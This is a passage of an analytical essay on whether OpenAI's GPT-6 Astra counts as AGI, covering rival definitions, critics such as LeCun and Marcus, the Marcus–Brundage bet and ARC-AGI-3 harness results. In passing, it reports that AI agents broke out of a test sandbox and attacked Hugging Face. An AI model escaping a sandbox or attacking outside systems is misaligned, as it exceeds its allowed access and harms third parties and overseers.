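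Agüera y Arcas explained the reasoning to Musser. He treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions, as *Levels of AGI* does, so the first large language models could be general even though they were barely articulate. Predicting the next word took so much knowledge of the world that the models could do things nobody had trained them to do, and users could ask them for an open-ended range of things. He suggests that language is an “AGI-complete” task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

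In people, language and reasoning are partly separate. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

He is right that generality and skill are different, and that a model able to attempt almost any written task is general in an important sense. But an open-ended set of tasks can still leave out a lot. For example, a model could take on an endless variety of written tasks and still be unable to learn a trade over several months, as most adults can.

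Two of the people who built up the AGI field disagree with him for other reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. Like Chollet, Bach is asking for efficiency, and his standard is well above human level. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. This is a weak objection, because AGI is supposed to match people and a machine that could do what Goertzel can do would be impressive. His better objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

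In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current models had reached AGI by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They said a machine shouldn't need perfection or universal expertise to count as generally intelligent, because we don't require either of people.

Turing's standard was whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum describes a 2025 trial in which people chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was which. They took the model for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. The result is evidence of fluent conversation, but five minutes is too short to reveal much about learning or long tasks. Chen and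 colleagues are right to reject perfection as a standard. But the models have gaps that no human expert has, such as forgetting a colleague's instructions overnight, and these matter for most jobs.

### What Brockman meant by the AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and closed the briefing with “Welcome to the AGI era”, as Fried (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

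His claim was vaguer than the slogan. At the same briefing he called AGI a “gray, fuzzy thing”, Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Fortune (2026) reports that he said AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of in the single moment he once expected. He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it. He was saying roughly when AGI arrives, so the claim would not be refuted if Astra fell short.

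He made it mainly because Astra can use a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and working the mouse and keyboard. Until now, programmers have had to write a separate connector for each program an AI system used, and many programs offer no way to connect. A model that can use the screen needs no connectors. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, gives OpenAI's results on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra completed 72.6% of the test at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Speed improved much more than ability, which fits Brockman's picture of gradual arrival better than the idea of a new era.

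In August 2025 Altman said that GPT-5 wasn't AGI because it did not go on learning after its release, Windows Central reported. Astra's weights don't change as people use it either. But Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a file of notes, as long as the system learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He said that notes had gone “unreasonably far”. If he is right, the learning that Altman found missing may already be partly in place, at least for anything that can be written down.

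OpenAI has a clear interest in calling its model AGI, because it wants businesses to hand whole jobs to the model. The term used to be legally awkward because of the company's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman can now use it more freely. Siegler quotes a report that, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a “mission concept or spiritual concept”.

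OpenAI as a company was more cautious. Its launch materials make no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called the term at best “an irrelevant marketing term” (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Brockman's remark is therefore hard to treat as a considered finding by OpenAI, though he may well believe it. He had already told Big Technology in the spring that text models were going to reach AGI.

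### Huang's declaration

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X that “AGI has arrived”. He congratulated OpenAI on training Astra with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised that 400,000 more were coming. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI.

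Huang didn't define AGI, and he had already declared it achieved in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says ‘We've achieved AGI.’*). According to TechSpot, in March he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI existed then, Astra can't have brought it in September, so Huang must have changed his standard or never had a precise one.

Huang's commercial interest is larger and more direct than Brockman's. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers. If people believed that Nvidia's chips had produced AGI, that would help the company sell more chips and raise the value of those shares. Investors seem to have been unimpressed, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) tries to explain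 why the market didn't care. Huang's interest doesn't make him wrong, but his post contains no evidence that a reader could weigh against that interest.

### How the claim held up

On 10 September the AGI Society, part of the research community that grew up around Goertzel's term, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

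The older proposals test very different abilities. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid for. Wozniak's Coffee Test requires it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra could not attempt without a robot body. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the comparison includes only evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society says that Astra has not been tested directly on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra might pass some of the missing tests if anyone ran them.

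The comparison also doesn't credit Astra with the proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced that same week, because a different and more capable internal model produced it. Abilities spread across several systems don't add up to one general system.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is more favourable. The foundation, which runs the ARC puzzles, called Astra a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test consists of small games with fixed rules and definite goals, while most real work has neither. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test with its standard scaffolding, where Astra scored 62.7%. It therefore treats a high score with that scaffolding as necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and Astra doesn't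 yet have one. Astra did get a near-perfect score with different scaffolding, and you could argue that this was fair because the scaffolding only let it keep its own reasoning, much as a person can remember the previous move. That is a good argument about Astra's ability, but the games it was tested on still had fixed rules.

Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved, CNA reported. He works for a rival of OpenAI, but he stands by his forecast of an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028. The new DeepMind Institute, which he helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to its launch essay, which Constantin quotes, today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but “we expect those gaps to be ...”. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was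 confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Marcus complained that Huang had offered “no evidence and no definitions”. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped to develop the definition based on ten human abilities but now argues from a harder list of tasks. The accusation has some force, but it doesn't supply the definition that Huang left out.

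### Which definitions Astra meets

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work without much supervision, and that is the natural standard for Brockman's claim. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Neither score compares Astra directly with workers, who would also fail some of the tasks. But Astra failed more than half of the AutomationBench workflows, so these results don't show that it outperforms people at most paid work.

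| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| General ability at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, but so did the language models of 2023 |
| "Emerging AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | Yes, but so did the ChatGPT of 2023 |
| Forrester's lowest stage | Yes, in Forrester's judgement |
| "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | Unsettled, because nobody has fixed the list of tasks |
| Ten human abilities | Unknown, with no published total for Astra |
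| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown outside small games with fixed rules |
| All the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (DeepMind Institute) | No, according to Legg |

Brockman and Huang can therefore defend using the term "AGI", but mostly with definitions that earlier models had already met. Forrester's definition is the main exception, but its lowest stage doesn't require a wide range of abilities.

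## The case that AGI is far off, or the wrong goal

People often confuse two kinds of AGI sceptic. Some think AGI is possible but that present methods won't reach it, or won't reach it soon, and a sufficiently capable machine would prove them wrong. Others think AGI is a bad goal, and would still think so if OpenAI built a system that met its own definition of AGI.

### LeCun and the physical world

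Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who mocked the 2023 letter, is the best-known critic of present methods. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company trying a different approach. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where the next symbol is fairly predictable, but he thinks most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict.

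In a video of a glass falling off a table, for example, no model can predict where each splinter will land. A network trained to predict every pixel of the next image would use much of its capacity on such details. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, turns the scene into a compact description and predicts only the next description, such as broken glass on the floor. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* contrasts this with generative models, which try to reconstruct the details. A machine with such a "world model" could predict the result of each possible action and choose the best action.

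According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun repeated in November that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He has often supported this claim with a rough calculation. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's eyes have sent the brain about the same amount of data in that time, at 2 megabytes a second.

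Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. And people blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence. They still learn through touch and movement what happens when they push a cup, so LeCun could still be right that intelligence needs experience of acting on the world. But leading models now train on images as well as text, so an argument about text alone doesn't cover everything the laboratories are doing.

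LeCun also argues that because a language model writes one token at a time, its errors accumulate and a long answer will probably go wrong somewhere (summarised in Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*). As with an agent's steps, the risk is much smaller if the model can correct its mistakes, and reasoning models do this much more often than the chatbots he first criticised.

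LeCun's position has wavered a little but not really changed. In March he said that language models were useful for writing code but were “not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all” (The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In June he allowed that better language models could be one path, though “kind of a slow way” (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). By July he was again calling them a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His startup, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, but until it builds something that a language model can't match, his case is mainly a criticism of his rivals.

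### Marcus and the problem of reliability

Gary Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks aren't enough by themselves. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. A neural network learns from examples and can respond to almost any request, but its answers may be plausible and false. Explicit rules allow a program to check a sum or a legal citation exactly, but they fail in situations the programmer didn't foresee. Marcus also thinks too many people treat the gains from larger models as a law of nature. In a talk described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he compared those gains to Moore's Law, which is only an observation that computer chips became denser over many years.

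His recent criticism is partly about money. In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cited studies in which companies got little return from AI as evidence that the models are still unreliable. Marcus conceded that the models may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. Weak profits are poor evidence about intelligence, though. Marcus himself predicted a price war between companies with similar models, which could wipe out profits even if the models were excellent.

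His technical argument has shifted more. In an interview on 7 November, he said that every company has surrounded its models with conventional programming since late 2023 and that none wants to admit it, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). Some evidence supports this. In March, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around the basic agent loop.

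But most of that code manages permissions, tools and memory, and contains no knowledge about the task. The symbolic programs of the 1980s, by contrast, held a specialist's knowledge as rules. And if Marcus is right that today's products are already hybrids, his old argument that neural networks alone can't reach AGI no longer applies to those products.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, provides better evidence for combining the two. Their program has no neural network, yet it solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural entry, the combination scored 32% in the contest, more than either scored alone. These scores are modest, but they suggest that the two methods fail on different puzzles.

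### The ten tasks

Marcus has also put his doubts in a form that others can check. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
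2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert.
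7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage say eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They allow some tailoring to each task, using about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Judges chosen by both men will decide who wins.

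Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct, finding that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four. Since then the strongest evidence of progress has been in games and mathematics. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to task 4, although those games are much simpler than most commercial games. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, with an average of about three hours of computing per problem.

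Many of OpenAI's results came with proofs that a computer can check, which is close to what task 10 requires. But Marcus and Brundage require a system to convert other people's proofs into that form, and to succeed with all 20 papers in a test set. For task 9, the judges would have to decide whether any of the solutions changes how mathematicians or scientists think, and a system could solve 90 hard problems without doing that.

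The books and screenplays look furthest away. *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post from August, sets a somewhat similar challenge, in which a model must turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure or visual novel as good as some of the best. Two AI models consulted for the post agreed that none could do so yet. AI models are odd judges of this, but writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer is presumably harder than the post's challenge. There is therefore serious evidence of success on only about four tasks, and Brundage needs eight within the remaining year. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance in an early copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, long before the mathematics results.

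A win for Brundage would be stronger evidence that AGI exists than a loss would be that it doesn't. For him to win, AI must do eight of the tasks, including at least two of the last four, which almost no human can do. A machine as capable as a good accountant or engineer in every respect could fail all four, and he would lose the bet.

### Data, creativity and bodies

Joscha Bach holds that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than today's models do, and people do learn from far less. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. A large model may be trained on more than 10 trillion, about a hundred thousand times as many. Its developer has to pay for that training only once, though, and can then run as many copies as there are chips for. The inefficiency matters more in jobs where little data exists, such as repairing a machine that is the only one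 of its type in a factory.

Bach's objection is about how a machine gets its abilities and doesn't address when AGI will arrive. Ben Goertzel also objects to a method, although in 2024 he thought human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years. In a 2023 paper, *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he argued that steadily improving language models was not a practical route to human-level AGI, though they could form part of one. His recent complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is consistent with this.

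OpenAI's mathematics weakens that complaint if creativity means solving problems that nobody else could solve, but less so if it means finding the problems. Hassabis has suggested a test of finding problems, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, in which AI would have to “come up with a new Riemann hypothesis”, a conjecture important enough to occupy mathematicians for generations, rather than answer other people's questions, however hard.

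Melanie Mitchell, who examined the TaskRabbit story, doubts that "cognitive" tasks form a separate category. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, which implies that a mind can think without a body. In a 2024 article in *Science*, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, she wrote that many people who study human and animal intelligence are sceptical of this, because people's thinking draws on physical and emotional experience and on living among others. She had made much the same point in 2021. When a nurse judges that a patient "doesn't look right", it is hard to say which part of the judgement is physical.

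Language models have since shown that some kinds of thinking, such as proving theorems, can be done very well without a body. Mitchell's argument is stronger for work such as nursing or teaching small children, and it is a good reason to question the step from "any cognitive task" to "any job".

For a time, these doubts about present methods were probably the majority view among researchers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey recorded opinion at that time, and what counts as a "current approach" changes. Someone who answered "unlikely" may have been thinking of larger chatbots, and might not count today's reasoning models and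 agents as the same approach.

The AAAI also asked respondents about the goal itself, and 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits rather than pursue AGI directly.

### Objections to the goal

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think AGI is barely a goal. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it a “vague signifier” for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that its vagueness helps technology companies raise billions while avoiding accountability. Their best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. His argument excuses emissions that occur now, though nobody knows when AGI will arrive or whether it would help.

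Their weakest claim is that ChatGPT is proficient at one thing, predicting words. Predicting words well enough turned out to require some skill at translation, programming and much else, and critics can accept this and still object to the hype.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more concerned that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises his essay, which argues that people debating extinction overlook the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm already directs. He would prefer modest, locally governed systems for healthcare, farming and education. As Hogarth suggested, a government can deal with both present and future harms, but money and attention are limited, and AGI has taken an enormous share of both.

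In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which they can write safety procedures. Engineers can list the conditions in which a heart monitor has to work and test it in each, but they can't write such a list for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can say when its testing is finished. Gebru and Torres also trace the ambition for AGI to movements with roots in eugenics, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on that history.

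This is probably the best argument against AGI as a goal. A hospital can still test a general model on one job, such as summarising patients' notes, and accept it for that job alone. But the model keeps all its other abilities, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test that was supposed to stay inside a sandbox. Narrow tools, however, break down on problems that fall between two of them, where a general system would be most useful.

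In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected several objections to making AGI the goal, none of which depends on AGI being impossible. They warn that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement between people who want different things. Researchers may also adopt a goal because it attracts money or suits the available technology, without anyone having shown that it is worthwhile. And aiming for "generality" can let a team put off deciding who will use its system and for what. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more people in choosing them.

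### Whether "general" means anything

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the charge of vagueness mathematical. He claims that nobody can call a system general without first specifying a range of tasks and how much each one counts. For a finite list of tasks, his measure of generality is:

G(A) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A; B), summed over every task τ in the family T

- A is the AI system, and T is the chosen family of tasks.
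- μ(τ) is the share of the total that task τ makes up.
- B is the system's budget of computing, memory, time and similar resources.
- Π(τ, A; B) is how well the system does the task within that budget, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a system scores 95% on office work and 40% on planning home repairs. If office work makes up 90% of the tasks, the system averages 89.5%. If the two kinds of work count equally, it averages 67.5%. With the bar for AGI set at 80%, the system would qualify under the first weighting but not the second.

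Defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem doesn't work, because no computer can solve some problems, such as telling which programs will eventually stop. Defining it as human-level intelligence doesn't work either, because people differ enormously and are not general themselves, since most of us can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. If the test is an average score, this can happen only to a system near the threshold, because moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most one percentage point. Another of his results is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Engineers can still test a particular system and estimate how often it fails.

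Majumdar is right that a claim of generality has to specify a range of tasks, but this is a demand for more detail, which some definitions already supply. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten domains a weight of 10% each, and Legg and Hutter's formula sets how much simple and complicated environments count. Both weightings are open to dispute. Majumdar also says he isn't denying the practical value of broad competence.

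Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, has a good answer to complaints about vagueness. He compares building AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Its boundary is vague, but a driver leaving New York still knows to go west. Similarly, a system that can do more kinds of work with less help is nearer to AGI by almost any definition. The comparison works less well near the end of the trip, because San Francisco and San Jose are both in the Bay Area but about fifty miles apart, and the driver has to know which one is the destination. Disputes over whether Astra is an AGI are partly about which definition to use.

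In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans contrasts AI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far away the Moon was. AI researchers have no accepted theory of what general intelligence is or why language models work so well, so they can see that AI is improving but don't know how far it has to go. AI has improved a lot since Evans wrote this in 2024, but researchers still have no such theory.

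### What a very capable system would settle

If a machine could do any desk job as well as a good professional, learn from its colleagues on the job, and cost less than a salary, Marcus would have to drop his complaint about reliability. Goertzel would have to drop his own objection if the work included original research. LeCun would be vindicated if the machine's makers had trained it on video to predict the consequences of its actions. Bach could still call its use of training text wasteful, but few employers would care. Mitchell's argument would still apply to work that needs a body.

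Most of the objections to the goal would still apply if AGI were built. Gebru's would become more urgent, because a more capable machine could do more harm in a situation that nobody had tested. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could still ask who had chosen this goal over others. Hanna and Bender could no longer claim that the machine does only one thing, but they could still ask who owned it and who had paid for it. The term would still be vague, but that would matter less for a machine that clearly qualified.

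### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics also dismiss the warnings about AGI as advertising. A company that says its product might destroy the world implies that the product is extremely powerful. Strict rules could also keep out smaller competitors. O'Sullivan, quoted on Slashdot, says the loudest prophets of superintelligence are “those building the very systems they warn against”, and calls the prophecy a strategy for power.

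The suspicion is reasonable in some cases. When Anthropic filed papers in October for its share sale, Zvi noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Evans thinks some of the warnings come from companies that want barriers to competition, but that many are sincere.

The claim that warnings about AGI are marketing fails as a general explanation, because many of the people who give them have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. The warnings are also older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually.

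Skeptics can have financial motives too. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to the headline of Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), and he has raised a billion dollars on the premise that his rivals are taking the wrong approach. Hanna and Bender have a book to sell, *The AI Con*. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but it would be unfair to examine the motives only of people who are worried.

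A speaker's motive matters when a claim rests on their word. If the head of an AI laboratory says that an unreleased model is frighteningly clever, there is good reason to wait for evidence, because he profits if people believe it. Motive matters much less when outsiders can check the evidence, as they could after the attack on Hugging Face, which, as the victim, had no reason to advertise OpenAI's agents.

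## Whether present systems fit Hogarth's description of AGI

In 2023, Hogarth defined AGI as a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. His "God-like" version would also understand its environment without supervision, and learn and develop by itself. Outsiders can now check some of these abilities. By late 2026 there was serious evidence about all four, though it came from several different systems.

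### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of whether a machine can make sense of an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize set out its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which shape it controls or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowing that green means "go" doesn't help.

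In an invented example, a player presses a key and sees a blue square move. After a few more moves, the player finds that the square can push yellow blocks. The level ends when every block is inside a frame. The next level adds a wall that stops blocks but not the square. The first level of each game is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Nothing happens until the player moves, so quick reactions don't matter.

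An agent's score for a level depends on how many moves it needs:

Level score = (h / a)²

- h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed the level.
- a is the number of moves the agent made.

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many, the most ARC Prize normally allows, gets 4%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that simply try everything. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%.

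To set the human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it paid them about $130 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each game they solved, and never mentioned AI. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that each game was solved by some people. A typical person would fail many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

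A forum user, momom2, called the method "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the contrast it wanted between people and machines. This is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and a test of human abilities can reasonably leave out games that people can't solve. But the criticism is a good reason not to conclude that a system that scores 60% is worse than an ordinary person.

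When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent would score about the same in a five-level game if it completed only the first level and took nearly four times as many moves as the baseline. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, about four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came in September.

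### Why Astra has two scores

People who test models often call the scaffolding around a model a harness. Astra's two harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work it could still use for its next move.

ARC Prize's standard harness treats all companies' models alike. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but the model can keep only what it writes down in visible notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record of the game when that record gets too long.

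OpenAI had tested these features in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

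ARC Prize then ran Astra in both harnesses at several settings for how much it reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with the effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from how the adapter handles the long record of the game.

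The dispute is over whether the higher score is fair. Chollet told The Decoder that he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The adapter meets that standard.

An experiment with Opus 4.6 shows why he draws the line there. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness while looking at three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On a version of one of those other games, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, partly because of the intelligence the researchers had put into it. On another, the score stayed at 0%.

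Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models were tested under similar conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including its own, used Astra's 99.9% instead. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still eightfold, and it took less than two months.

The 99.9% score is the more useful figure for judging Hogarth's description, because he was interested in what a machine could do. TNW objects that the system with this score is an assembled product, not just a model. That is true, but an AGI might well be an assembled product too.

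Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its older puzzles, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own code for colours, in which 3 means green, without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and makes them unlike the public ones. A company could still generate thousands of games in the same style, and training on them might explain part of the rise since March.

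Astra's low number of moves is harder to explain. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they solved. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score ignores time and computing, which gave Astra an advantage. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while a person's attempt cost ARC Prize about $13.

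Richer games provide some evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and there is a lot of advice online about the original.

### Robots on a production line

A workshop is less predictable than the ARC games, because parts slip and people leave things in the wrong place.

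The best recent result from such a setting comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5. It sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is much better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because nobody stops a production line to rearrange the parts for a robot. But at that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would get 40 wrong, and somebody would have to find and correct them.

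People had also decided that the parts needed sorting and what counted as sorted. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, but they are similarly limited because their makers first map the streets and test the cars there for a long time. Hogarth's machine would have to enter an unfamiliar workshop or town and work out for itself what was going on, as Astra does in a game, and neither the robot nor the taxis have shown they can do this.

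### Learning that lasts

Astra learns within a game. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for its notes, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In another setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a path and added others to handle combat, predict the movements of patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

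Those programs made Astra better at the maze while it was playing, without any change to its weights. Hogarth's phrase about a system that learns and develops by itself fits this quite well over a few hours, but much less well over months. ARC-AGI-3 treats every game as a first encounter, so it can't show whether a system is better at its fiftieth game than at its first, as a person probably would be.

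A system could also learn by changing its own weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a method for this called SEAL on a small language model:

1. The model read a passage and wrote its own study notes, such as a list of things the passage implied.
2. The researchers trained the model on those notes.
3. The model answered questions about the passage without being able to look at it.
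4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the kinds of notes that had led to better answers.

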